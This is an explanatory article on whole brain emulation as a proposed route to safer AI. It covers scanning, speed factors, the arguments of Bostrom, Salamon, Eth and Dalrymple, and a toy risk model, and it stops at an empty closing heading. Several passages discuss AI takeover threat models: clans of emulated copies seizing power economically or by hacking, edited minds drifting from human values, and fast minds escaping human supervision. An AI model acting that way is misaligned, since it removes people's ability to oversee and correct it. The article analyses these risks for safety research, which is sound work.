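# Whole-brain emulation as a way to reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence

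## What whole brain emulation is and how it entered the debate on AI risk

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the working structure of a particular brain into software. The resulting computer model, called an emulation, would reproduce the brain's causal workings closely enough to behave as the brain would. Uploading means emulating a particular person's brain with the intention that the person's mind continues in the emulation. Human emulations are hypothetical, and meaningful progress so far has been limited to small animals such as worms, flies and young fish. The idea belongs mainly to neuroscience and computing, but since about 2009 a small group of researchers has also treated it as a possible way to make advanced AI less dangerous. Others think that pursuing it would increase the danger, or that it will come too late to matter.

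### Emulation, simulation and brain-inspired AI

The term "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator mimics a program or a machine by reproducing its low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, applied the term to brains and distinguished emulation from simulation in a way that later authors have kept. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation matches the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some chosen level of detail.

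Sandberg and Bostrom also define emulation formally. Suppose a brain in state x(t) receives input I and moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), while producing output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own rules, F and G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original. They suggest a weaker test, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the original might well have done whatever the emulation does.

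Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that even a recording of a whole life would be enough. They estimate that such a recording would contain under 2 × 10^14 bits, whereas a brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths spread across a matrix of 10^22 possible connections. A chatbot built from a dead person's messages is therefore not an emulation, even if it is convincing.

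Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements in brain emulation. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn, but it is not a copy of any particular person. An individual emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of one scanned brain. Above that they place emulations that can fill a human social role, those with conscious experience, and those that count as the original person surviving. The safety arguments need at least the individual level, because much of their appeal lies in knowing whose mind is running. A generic human-level mind with no history would be much closer to an unfamiliar AI.

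Emulation is one of several routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do nearly all cognitive work at human level or above. De novo AI is AI that people design and train from scratch, as they do today's language models. Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person. Much of the later dispute is about the border between emulation and neuromorphic AI. A team that works out how the cortex learns, but never finishes scanning anyone's brain, has knowledge it could use to build neuromorphic AI but has no emulation. Spillover is the use of knowledge or data from emulation research to build other kinds of AI. It matters more if neuromorphic AI is less safe than other forms, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises his view in *Whole brain emulation*.

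### From a brain to a running model

In a 2013 paper, Eth and colleagues divide whole brain emulation into four parts. Researchers would have to scan a brain, turn the scan into a model, run that model on suitable hardware, and give it a simulated body and surroundings.

Whole-brain emulation relies on the hope that a brain can be emulated without understanding how it produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares emulation to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the software, provided they understand the language it was written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small parts such as synapses and cells. Sandberg and Bostrom call the corresponding physical assumption scale separation, meaning that there is a level between the atom and the whole brain below which the details do not matter to the behaviour above.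 They say that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

Scanning would almost certainly destroy the brain, at least at first, so a person who wanted to be uploaded would have to be dead already or accept that the scan would kill them. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically or by freezing, cut it into sections that may be only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, typically with an electron microscope. The experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap thought that a scan would need to resolve about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A living brain moves too much for that. In cats, the pulse alone shifts brain tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres. X-rays strong enough to show the detail would harm the tissue, and the diffusion of water limits magnetic resonance imaging of a living brain to about 7.7 micrometres, more than a thousand times too coarse. Sandberg and Bostrom leave open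 the possibility that very advanced nanomachines could scan a living brain from inside, but nobody yet knows whether such machines are feasible.

The scan yields a stack of images, which software then turns into a model by aligning the sections, tracing each neuron through them and identifying the synapses. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses that connect them. An emulation also requires data on how strongly each synapse acts, which chemicals it uses and how excitable each cell is, and electron microscopy captures little of this. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore add a step before the scan, recording activity in the living brain both to set the model's parameters and to check its predictions afterwards. The modellers also need the update rules, which describe how synapses and neurons change with experience and so how a brain learns. Without them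 an emulation couldn't form new memories. Unfortunately, these rules are also the sort of knowledge that a builder of neuromorphic AI would most like to have.

The computing power needed to run the model depends on where scale separation occurs, and each more detailed level requires much more. Most workshop participants guessed that the separation lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. A couple thought that early emulations might need to include the states of individual protein complexes.

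An emulation would probably need a body and surroundings as well as a brain. People deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days, and an emulation with no inputs would presumably fare no better. Sandberg and Bostrom describe giving it either a simulated body in a virtual world or a robot body in the physical world. Some learned control of movement resides in the spinal cord, so an emulation made without scanning the cord might spend subjective months almost paralysed while it adapted to a generic one.

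### What changes when a mind is software

A running emulation is a program plus a very large file holding its current state. An operator can save the file, stop the program, and restart it later from the same point. If the hardware fails, a backup will run on a new machine. The operator can also load the file on a second machine while the original keeps running. The two minds then share a past but diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson thought copying was the most dramatic consequence of uploading, because new copies would need no childhood or schooling, so their population could grow as fast as factories could make hardware.

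An emulation's speed is adjustable too. The speed factor, s, is the number of subjective years (years as a mind experiences them) lived per calendar year. A biological human has s = 1, while an emulation at s = 10 lives ten subjective years in one calendar year. If computing power is the last obstacle to be overcome, the first emulations will probably run slower than people. Speed also limits how far apart the computers running an emulation can be. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across the brain in about a millisecond, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so at normal speed the computers must be within 300 kilometres of each other to avoid adding delays. At s = 1,000, they must be within 300 metres.

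### Why anyone connected this with AI risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) presented joint work with her colleague Carl Shulman and argued that AI is a source of this risk. She argued that anything intelligent with goals will rearrange the world to suit them, and that the more intelligent it is, the deeper the changes can go. Most very large changes would kill people, even if nobody intended it. Because a machine could have any of an enormous range of goals, she compared building a powerful AI whose goals leave room for humans to threading a needle. She added that the change could happen quickly, because software spreads across all available hardware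 as soon as it works, faster chips make an AI think faster, copies of one program may coordinate easily, and an AI that can do AI research can work on improving itself.

People who accept this reasoning still differ on how likely the disaster is. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that superhuman AGI would most likely wipe out humanity. Someone who thinks the odds are far lower has much less reason to want brain emulation developed first.

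In that context, an emulation is attractive because it would be a human-level machine mind whose values came from a human being instead of from a training process nobody fully understands. Most of the debate since has been about how far that advantage would still hold once the emulation was copied, edited and run a thousand times faster.

### From Hanson to the 2025 report

The idea of whole brain emulation predates concern about AI risk. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined artificial parts gradually replacing the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Ralph Merkle made the first careful technical analysis in 1989.

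Hanson, who had by then spent nine years in AI research, asked in 1994 what would follow if AI proved very hard and uploads came first. His answer was mostly economic: a population explosion among uploads, falling wages, rising total wealth, and selection for the few people most willing to be copied and to work for little. He opposed delaying uploads because he thought a later transition would be more sudden and more unequal. He hardly discussed extinction by AI. AI appears at the end of the essay, where it eventually ends the upload era.

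The 2008 roadmap came out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the organisers deliberately left social and ethical questions off the agenda. In it, Sandberg and Bostrom don't list safer AI among their reasons for interest in emulation. They do list the use of partial results in neuromorphic engineering as a benefit, with AI as one application. Later critics called this spillover and considered it a drawback.

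The safety argument developed over the next few years in discussions at the Singularity Institute and Oxford. Salamon, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene all spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009. According to Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an informal poll at a workshop there found that the vast majority of participants expected emulation to allow a safer entrance to AGI. The poll is weak evidence, since it collected opinions from people who had chosen to attend such a workshop, but it does record what that community believed. Meanwhile, Shulman (2010) examined the dangers of emulations themselves, arguing in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* that competition could favour groups of copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values or might help to solve problems of global coordination.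 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered considerations on both sides, and most later discussions draw on it.

Interest continued through occasional meetings. Carboncopies' 2019 workshop, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, featured Koene's interviews with Sandberg, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. By 2023 the pace of AI had changed the tone of the discussion. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a keynote by Sandberg titled "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" A year later the institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley to discuss whether emulation and other neurotechnology could guide AGI alignment, the work of making AGI's behaviour fit human values.

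In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues published the most thorough technical update since the roadmap. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the aims of brain emulation. They list easier AI alignment as one of several motives, along with basic science and testing treatments, and leave aside ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality.

### Three different proposals

The claim that emulation would make AI safer can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them. These meanings are called (a), (b) and (c) from here on.

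Proposal (a) is that emulations arrive before any other kind of AGI and become the first human-level machine minds. This is Hanson's scenario with a safety argument added. It depends heavily on the order of arrival, and it may only delay other AGI. Salamon points out that a world of emulations isn't stable, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. The period therefore ends either in AGI or in a lasting halt to the research.

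Proposal (b) is to emulate a few trusted people to do safety work at speed. In Salamon's example, the leading side in an arms race is four years ahead. If it has emulations running at s = 1,000, those four years become 4,000 subjective years in which to design careful precautions. The proposal needs only a handful of scans, but it requires a large s and good copies of the right people. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wanted the first widely deployed emulations to be mentally stable, loyal to the existing order or to the human population, and humane in their moral sentiments. An emulation with subtly damaged judgement could fail all of these criteria and still do well in conversation.

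Proposal (c) is that most people are uploaded. It comes from a remark by Salamon about "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Uploads would speed up along with their computers, so the hardware would not get faster relative to them. Salamon was talking about researchers keeping track of their experimental AI programs. Extending the point to all of humanity is a further step, and it adds requirements that the other two proposals can largely avoid: scanning cheap enough for billions of people, and billions of people willing to undergo it. It matters a great deal to those people whether the emulation is the same person surviving or only a very good copy, whereas a safety project staffed by copies could go ahead without settling the question.

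## Arguments that human emulations would make the arrival of advanced AI safer

Proposal (a), in which emulations are the first human-level machine minds, makes sense only if emulations are safer than de novo AI. Proposal (b), a small emulated safety team, depends more on speed, because the team must finish its work before anyone builds an unsafe AGI. Both rest on the assumption that an emulation would keep roughly the motives of the person it came from.

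### Bostrom's three reasons

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave three reasons why emulations might be safer than other AI, but had doubts about all of them. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists both the reasons and the doubts.

One argument is that people would understand emulations better than an unfamiliar AI, and so could better predict their behavior. An emulation would behave like the human it came from, and people have long experience of how human minds behave and go wrong. This is plausible for an unmodified emulation in ordinary circumstances. But Bostrom pointed out that we have much less idea how modified emulations would behave, and operators would have obvious reasons to modify them. He also noted that an AI, unlike the brain, can be designed to be easy to understand.

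Another reason is that emulations would inherit human values. The argument goes like this:

1. A person's motives depend on the physical structure of their brain.
2. A sufficiently faithful emulation reproduces that structure.
3. Human motives, whatever their faults, are compatible with humanity's survival.
4. So an emulation would start out with motives compatible with humanity's survival, and nobody would have to write those motives down.

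This argument assumes that emulations would be "sufficiently faithful" to keep the original person's values. Bostrom suspected that preserving those values might take a more accurate copy than making an economically useful worker. If so, a company could sell emulations that write good software before it had any with the original person's conscience. It would also lack a clear standard to meet, because scientists have no consensus on what a "good enough" emulation is, according to a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute. Linssen and Koene's *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* treats fidelity as something that modellers trade off against the cost of collecting data and running the model, using functional tests as a guide. Such tests are probably easier to write for memory or arithmetic than for honesty under temptation.

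Human motives are also a mix of good and bad. Bostrom observed that humans are often not very nice and doubted that human nature is a desirable template. Salamon conceded the same point in her talk by showing a picture of marching soldiers. Humanity has survived its own motives so far, but in a world where no individual was vastly more capable than everyone else.

Bostrom's remaining reason is that emulations might produce a slower takeoff, which would give people more warning. A takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from about human level to far beyond it. An emulation would be no smarter than the person it came from. The easy ways to get more out of it are to run more copies or run them faster, and both take hardware, so growth might be gradual enough for people to notice problems and respond. *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a 2011 post to a transhumanist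 mailing list, goes further and concludes that no single agent would be likely to become dominant, with a partial exception for huge numbers of copies of one person.

Bostrom wasn't sure that the takeoff would be slower. Much depends on how much spare computing power exists when the first emulation works, since copies could fill it immediately. The reading group's summary also suggests that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt if a nearly finished emulation were useless and a finished one could run on thousands of machines the next day. The years of scanning beforehand would need a large industrial plant and be hard to hide, so the world would probably have plenty of warning that emulations were coming, but it might have little time to react once they arrived. A slow takeoff also has a drawback in Bostrom's view, because it makes a multipolar outcome more likely, in which several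 powers compete and nobody can enforce restraint.

All three reasons support proposal (a). Proposal (b) depends mainly on the one about inherited motives, which has to hold only for a few carefully chosen people. Someone with a fairly low opinion of the average human could therefore still support (b).

### One dangerous transition or two

Even if emulations came first, de novo AI would probably follow. Bostrom's biggest reservation about proposal (a) was that humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions when it might have gone through only one.

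A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. Let r be the chance that going straight to de novo AI ends in existential catastrophe. Let e be the chance that the arrival of emulations does, and let q be the chance that de novo AI does when it arrives in a world that already has emulations. Emulation first is safer only if

e + (1 − e)q < r.

Suppose r is 20% and e is 5%. Then q has to be below about 16%, so emulations would have to cut the risk from AI by about a fifth to break even. If r is 80% instead, they would only have to cut it to about 79%. If r is 5% or less, no reduction is enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation is stronger for people who are pessimistic about humans solving the problem of controlling AI.

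Bostrom saw several ways in which emulations might reduce the risk of the second transition, from emulation to AI. That transition should be less explosive, because the world would already contain many fast minds. Controlling an AI is probably easier for minds that are closer to it in ability. The group that led in emulation might also have a longer lead in AI, and so could develop it with less interference from rivals. Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk of both transitions is unclear.

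Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, favored emulation more firmly. He plotted the expected safety of de novo AI, neuromorphic AI and emulation against their similarity to a human brain, which gave a J-shaped curve with neuromorphic AI at the bottom. A somewhat brain-like system is messier than a clean design, and so is harder to align with any chosen values. Only a system very close to a real brain would also have compassion and other human values, and its expected safety would then be higher than that of de novo AI. Eth drew the curve from reasoning, without data. A developer would most need to know how close to a brain a system must be before it starts getting safer, and nobody knows this.

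Eth gave several reasons to think the first emulations would be relatively safe. Brains tolerate small faults, so minor errors in the copy might do little harm. Psychologists and psychiatrists already have ways to screen people for antisocial tendencies. An unsafe emulation would be one more human-level mind among seven billion, none of which had taken over the world. And the brain is so complicated that an emulation would find it hard to improve itself quickly, so people would have a chance to stop it.

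Eth agreed with Bostrom that the later move to de novo AI would be the larger danger, but he expected emulations to handle it better than biological humans would. Emulations could think faster and supply far more of the observations and feedback from which an AI might learn human values. He also expected them to be more ethical than average, since more people would want to upload someone more ethical than themselves than someone less ethical. If such emulations couldn't build a safe AGI, he argued, biological humans would be even less likely to.

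This last argument leaves out that a team better able to build a safe AGI is also better able to build an unsafe one, and sooner. Eth partly recognised the problem, noting that if market forces decided whom to copy, employers would select workers for profitability rather than ethics, and that fierce competition could lead firms to treat safeguards as luxuries.

Eth's case is also partly out of date. He assumed that somebody would have to specify values such as fairness in terms an AGI could understand, which he called a Herculean task. Language models trained on human writing now have a rich model of human values, although a system can represent those values without acting on them. Emulation therefore still has the advantage Eth described, but it is smaller than it looked in 2017.

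Eth thought that speeding up emulation would be good only if it didn't raise the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first. He favoured work on nanoscale probes that could record activity inside a living brain, because he thought that emulation would need them and that neuromorphic AI might not. The central question about spillover is whether researchers can advance one technology without advancing the other.

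### Stretching a lead with speed

Salamon and Shulman's arguments are mostly about what a careful group could do with emulations, so they fit proposal (b) best. In an arms race, they argue, the leading side is tempted to skip safety work for fear of losing its lead. If the leader has emulations that run s times as fast as a human brain, a lead of L calendar years becomes L × s subjective years, so the leader has time to be careful.

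The four-year lead in Salamon's example is the lead the United States had over the next country in building the atomic bomb. Her 4,000 subjective years assume that emulations run 1,000 times faster than humans (s = 1,000). *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, puts the limit with current hardware at around five times human speed. At s = 5, the same lead gives only 20 subjective years. Twenty years of work by a good team would still be valuable, but it's roughly half a career.

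The calculation assumes that the rival doesn't catch up, but an emulation is a file, and a rival that stole it would have the same people running at the same speed. The extra time is also time for thinking, and some projects are held up by experiments instead. At s = 1,000, an experiment that occupies a computer for a month takes 83 subjective years. That delay might matter little to a team working on mathematical theory, but a team that learned mainly by training AI systems and looking at the results would spend most of its 4,000 years waiting.

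They also argue that copies of one person would coordinate easily. The copies' shared past and values should reduce rivalry and mistrust between them. That would help a safety team, and under proposal (a) it might let a large bloc of emulations hold back a race. But copies also share blind spots, so a flaw that one misses will probably get past the others. A team could add different people to catch more mistakes, but it would lose some of the easy coordination. Salamon herself raised the more worrying possibility that a clan of copies could use the same advantage to take over, either economically or by hacking.

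Their third argument is that emulations can be tested more thoroughly than biological people, who cannot take the same test twice under identical conditions because they remember the first attempt. An operator can restore an emulation's saved state and rerun the test as often as needed, changing one detail each time. Salamon suggested that an organisation could test a person thoroughly in this way and then place the emulation in a very carefully defined role. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can be observed at any time, and called the vision "sort of dystopic". She also thought moral objections might prevent it.

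The same method could limit drift. An operator could save an emulation on a good day and restore that state whenever its goals or mood began to change. However, the restored emulation would lose everything it had learned since the save. A researcher restored every Monday could check a proof or review code, but couldn't spend centuries coming to understand a hard problem. A safety team would have to choose between reliable members and members who use the whole lead.

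Salamon saw the present as an unstable state that could end in extinction, totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion, whether controlled or uncontrolled. She concluded that emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome. She was least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive before other kinds of advanced AI.

### Running alignment researchers faster

In 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, gave a ten-minute talk outlining something like a project plan for proposal (b). He said it was the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written dialogue between Dalrymple, Sandberg and others, explains the plan's appeal. Most people who want AI to go well try either to slow AGI down or to make alignment research more productive. Dalrymple's plan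 would upload researchers, without otherwise changing them, and run them faster. OpenAI's Superalignment project similarly aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, but there might be better reason to trust a researcher copied from a human than a language model.

The plan works only if human researchers could solve alignment given enough time, if emulation could give them that time before anyone builds AGI, and if the emulations were trustworthy enough to do the job. Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about the first condition. One thought that a community of ordinary alignment researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years, if it's solvable at all. Another guessed that the same community would pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and that everyone would die at the end of the hundred years.

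Both are guesses, and which is closer to the truth depends on whether the researchers could tell a wrong answer from a right one. In mathematics, extra time usually helps because somebody eventually finds the error in a bad proof. But an alignment method might pass every available test and then fail on the first AI powerful enough to be dangerous, when there is no second attempt. A century would help a great deal if the researchers had some way to discover such failures early, but if they had only each other's opinions of what sounds right, they might spend it refining a flawed method.

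Other commenters asked whether the pessimistic reply would still apply to a team chosen for unusual caution, and whether it assumed that somebody must build AGI when the time is up. A cautious team could decide that no method was good enough yet and advise everyone to wait. But another critic pointed out that not building strong AGI is already a perfectly effective safety strategy, and humanity isn't following it. Companies that ignore this advice from biological people seem unlikely to take it from emulated ones.

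Fast researchers might also speed up AI capabilities. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* observes that public AI safety research has so far failed to find a way to align AGI while meaningfully accelerating AI capabilities. If that pattern continued, an emulated team would produce both alignment and capabilities results faster, and its safety would depend on keeping the dangerous results secret.

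More fundamentally, Dalrymple thought that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, because nobody has worked out the update rules. One commenter argued that such an emulation would be of little use. An emulation of a mathematics olympiad medallist, scanned at the door of the exam room, might well pass the exam, but only because the medallist had already done months of learning. An emulation of the physicist Edward Witten with the same defect would know a lot of string theory but never write another groundbreaking paper. Alignment is still unsolved, so an emulation working on it would have to learn things that no one knew before the scan.

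Dalrymple thought emulations that couldn't learn might still be enough if there were many of them and their notes were stored elsewhere. This relies on a hypothesis called factored cognition, which holds that people can break a hard intellectual problem into pieces small enough for a mind to handle without long-term memory. He was very uncertain whether the hypothesis is true. He also didn't think the plan would save the world even if the emulations could form memories, which was part of the reason he was no longer pursuing it.

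### Whether an emulated person would stay trustworthy

Even a perfect copy of a decent person would face a situation that no decent person has faced before. The usual checks on human behaviour depend on people having similar abilities and needing one another. An emulation running at high speed with thousands of copies would need other people much less. People have often misused power, and choosing a kind person to emulate may not be enough to prevent that.

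Running much faster than biological people would isolate an emulation from them. At 1,000 times human speed (s = 1,000), an emulation would wait almost 17 subjective hours for a biological colleague who takes one minute to answer a question. Ordinary conversation with biological people would be impossible, and so would close supervision by them. Emulations could keep one another company, and small groups have suited humans for most of their history. The hardware for one emulation at ten times human speed would support about ten at normal speed, so an operator could provide company by running more emulations at a slower speed, but the lead-time argument depends on their being fast.

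Nobody has observed a human mind that has lived for 200 years, let alone 4,000. Suppose a person has a one in a thousand chance per subjective year of changing in some lasting and dangerous way. The chance of this happening is about 2% over 20 years and about 98% over 4,000 years. The rate is invented, and a group could reduce the risk by watching its members and restoring earlier versions, but the example shows how an emulation could be safe enough for the shorter project and not for the longer one.

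Imperfect copying makes the problem worse. The 2026 memo points out that common drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people think and feel. If an emulation's update rules were slightly wrong, the person might seem normal at first but later change in learning, emotions and personality, much as someone does after long exposure to a drug. The memo suggests that uploading somebody could produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". This would be a serious danger if that person were responsible for designing AGI, rather than the nuisance it would be in an office worker.

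A participant in the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan was more optimistic, arguing that human minds mostly fail in human ways and that people know the signs. This argument depends on whether emulations would be properly human or merely "humanish", meaning similar in behaviour but different inside. Researchers could test this by checking whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as they would in a biological brain. The participants were much more suspicious of the shortcut of training a large AI model to predict brain activity. Such a model might imitate a person very well in familiar situations but behave differently from that person in new ones. The reason to trust an emulation is that it has the same internal workings as the person, and a good imitation doesn't ensure that.

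### Making emulations smarter

Another commenter on the dialogue doubted that faster alignment researchers would be enough, but expected uploading to succeed because it would also make it possible to upgrade the researchers' intelligence. If that's right, proposal (b) needs emulations that are more intelligent than anyone alive, and upgrading them could change their inherited values.

The crudest way to make emulations more intelligent would be artificial evolution. An operator would make many copies of an emulation, alter each brain slightly, and repeat the process with the copies that tested as more intelligent. This wouldn't require much understanding of how brains work, which also makes it dangerous, because the operator would know little about what else was changing. Small shifts in values could accumulate over generations and leave a mind with very little of the original person's concern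 for others.

The operator could reduce the drift by leaving a long interval between generations, so that each improved group had time to work out how to protect its values in the next. Or the operator could stop the process early, when the minds were somewhat smarter than humans, and have them design a safe de novo AI. An emulation's intelligence is also hard to measure quickly, because the emulation needs time to attempt difficult tasks, so other emulations running at the same speed would have a good chance to watch what was happening. But a single group in a hurry could skip these precautions, so the approach looks much safer if one responsible organisation controls emulation or if governments regulate it strictly.

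The choice of people to emulate could make matters worse. Early scanning would be destructive and uncertain, so it would attract people with a high tolerance for risk. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so anyone willing to evolve copies of themselves must accept creating many psychologically broken ones. Someone who can accept that may not be the best person to protect human values.

Emulations might fail differently from de novo AI. An AI with entirely alien goals would probably have no interest in people. A corrupted emulation might keep some human values and lose others, which could lead to a bad future that is still better than extinction. The outcome could also be worse than extinction, because humans are capable of malice.

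Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Eth was more hopeful, since an emulation wouldn't want to turn itself into somebody it disliked. But wanting to avoid a change doesn't help much if the change is hard to detect. The 2026 memo argues that the effects of altering a brain would probably be harder to interpret than those of altering an AI whose designers control its architecture.

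### Emulations compared with a well-studied AI

Most of the early arguments compared emulations with an AI that nobody knew anything about. The memo predicts that AGI will arrive before emulations, so it compares them with AI systems that developers would have spent years designing, aligning and testing by the time anyone could emulate a safety researcher. Developers would also be able to see far more of what happened inside those systems. The memo therefore questions whether a human emulation would be more trustworthy than such an AI, and adds that it would be a very expensive way to get work that AI or ordinary employees could do.

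This objection is strong if the work on aligning AI has gone well, but then there's much less need for an emulated safety team. Emulations would be most valuable if AI systems were powerful and their developers still couldn't trust them, and in that situation the memo's comparison is much less reassuring. According to the memo, emulations might matter if governments halted further AGI development for long enough to produce them, but this is unlikely.

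A more modest use of emulations is to learn about human values. Foresight Institute has suggested that emulation could advance the understanding of human nature in a way that makes alignment possible. Researchers could study an emulated person's judgements in detail, or give the person a very long time to reflect and see what they concluded. This would need few emulations and would give them no power.

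The memo gives reasons for doubt here too. Language models already capture much about human values, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. One emulated person might also be a poor guide to what other people value. If studies of the brain's reward circuits helped with alignment, their results would probably be available long before a complete emulation. A record of someone's reflections over many subjective years would be harder to get by other means, but the emulation would have to learn accurately over long periods, and the record would be difficult to check because there would be no biological original to compare it with.

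## Whether uploading most people would lower risk per unit of subjective time

Unlike the other two proposals, proposal (c), in which most people upload, relies on the idea that some dangers occur at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast people think. Asteroid impacts are one example. If people lived 1,000 subjective years in each calendar year, their risk from asteroids per subjective year would be a thousand times lower. But many dangers come from people, and those would probably speed up too.

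### State risk and step risk

Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in *Superintelligence*, and EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* summarises the distinction. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. If nobody deflects asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth is higher by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition. Humanity faces it once, during the move, and the total risk doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

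Natural risks are mostly state risks. Nuclear war is also a state risk for as long as rival countries keep their missiles. The arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Living faster could directly reduce only the state risks that accumulate with calendar time.

### A simple model

The model below is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. It treats every danger as a state risk, which is wrong for AI but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. The model has four quantities, whose letters have nothing to do with the labels of the three proposals:

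- n is the natural hazard per calendar year, from things like asteroids and volcanoes.
- c is the hazard per calendar year from AI progress that keeps to the calendar, for instance because it has to wait for new chip factories.
- a is the hazard per subjective year from what people themselves do, such as fighting wars or having accidents with dangerous technology.
- s is the speed factor.

In one calendar year people live s subjective years, so for small values the risk per calendar year is n + c + s·a. Dividing by s gives the risk per subjective year:

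(n + c)/s + a

Let n be 0.000001, c be 0.01 and a be 0.001. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) provides some support for the value of n. It cites an estimate that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the long record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. In a simulation, the paper also sets today's hazard from human activity at about 0.1% a year, following the economist Nicholas Stern, so there is at least a precedent for the value of a. The value of c is invented, and it is large because the argument mainly interests people who think AI is the biggest danger.

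| Speed factor s | Risk per subjective year | Hazard per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.30% | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.01 |

A hazard can be greater than 1 because it is a rate. If the hazard is h per year, the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−h), so a hazard of 1.01 means a chance of about 64%.

Most of the improvement comes at modest speeds. At s = 10, the two terms in the formula are equal and the risk per subjective year is down to 0.20%. Further speed cannot bring it below a, which is 0.10%. Natural hazards hardly affect the result, since n is ten thousand times smaller than c, so the asteroid example illustrates the argument well but accounts for almost none of the benefit. Nearly all of the benefit depends on whether the risk measured by c really accumulates with calendar time rather than subjective time.

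### Whether AI progress would speed up too

Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), an article on the effects of faster computing, points out that "if everything speeded up equally, there would be no change." Speeding up is only meaningful when one kind of event happens faster relative to another.

If emulated AI researchers work s times as fast and nothing else holds them up, the hazard from AI progress accumulates per subjective year. This moves c into a, which becomes 0.011, so the risk per subjective year is 1.1% at every speed. Uploading still spreads the natural hazard over more subjective years, but this lowers the risk per subjective year by only about one in a million. At s = 1,000, the hazard per calendar year is 11, so the average wait for a catastrophe is about 33 days.

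Salamon and Shulman's point about "subjectively slower computers" is a reason to think that part of c would stay the same. If chips double in performance every 18 months, an emulation with a fixed speed factor of 1,000 experiences 1,500 years between doublings. An emulation that moves to each new generation of chips speeds up with them, so its experimental AI programs would always seem to it to run at about the same speed.

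This works for hardware, but AI also improves because people find better algorithms. Sandberg cites an estimate that gains from algorithms are often 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. If the hazard divides the same way, a third to a half of c comes from algorithms. Moving that share from c to a makes the risk per subjective year 0.43 to 0.60% at s = 1,000. Uploading would then roughly halve the risk per subjective year, instead of cutting it to a tenth.

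Even this split is uncertain in both directions. Researchers test algorithms by running them on computers, so some algorithmic progress would have to wait for hardware. But emulated engineers could design better chips and factories in very little calendar time, although building the factories would still take a while.

Assuming both a high s and scarce hardware is also a problem, because a world that can run most of its population at 1,000 times human speed already has an enormous amount of computing power. If anyone could divert some of it to AI, progress would depend mostly on ideas, and the emulations would produce ideas quickly. The hardware limit is therefore likely to be weakest at the speeds where the model depends on it most. Assuming scarce hardware would be more convincing at s = 5, which is about the limit the 2026 memo gives for current hardware.

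### The speed gap between people and AI

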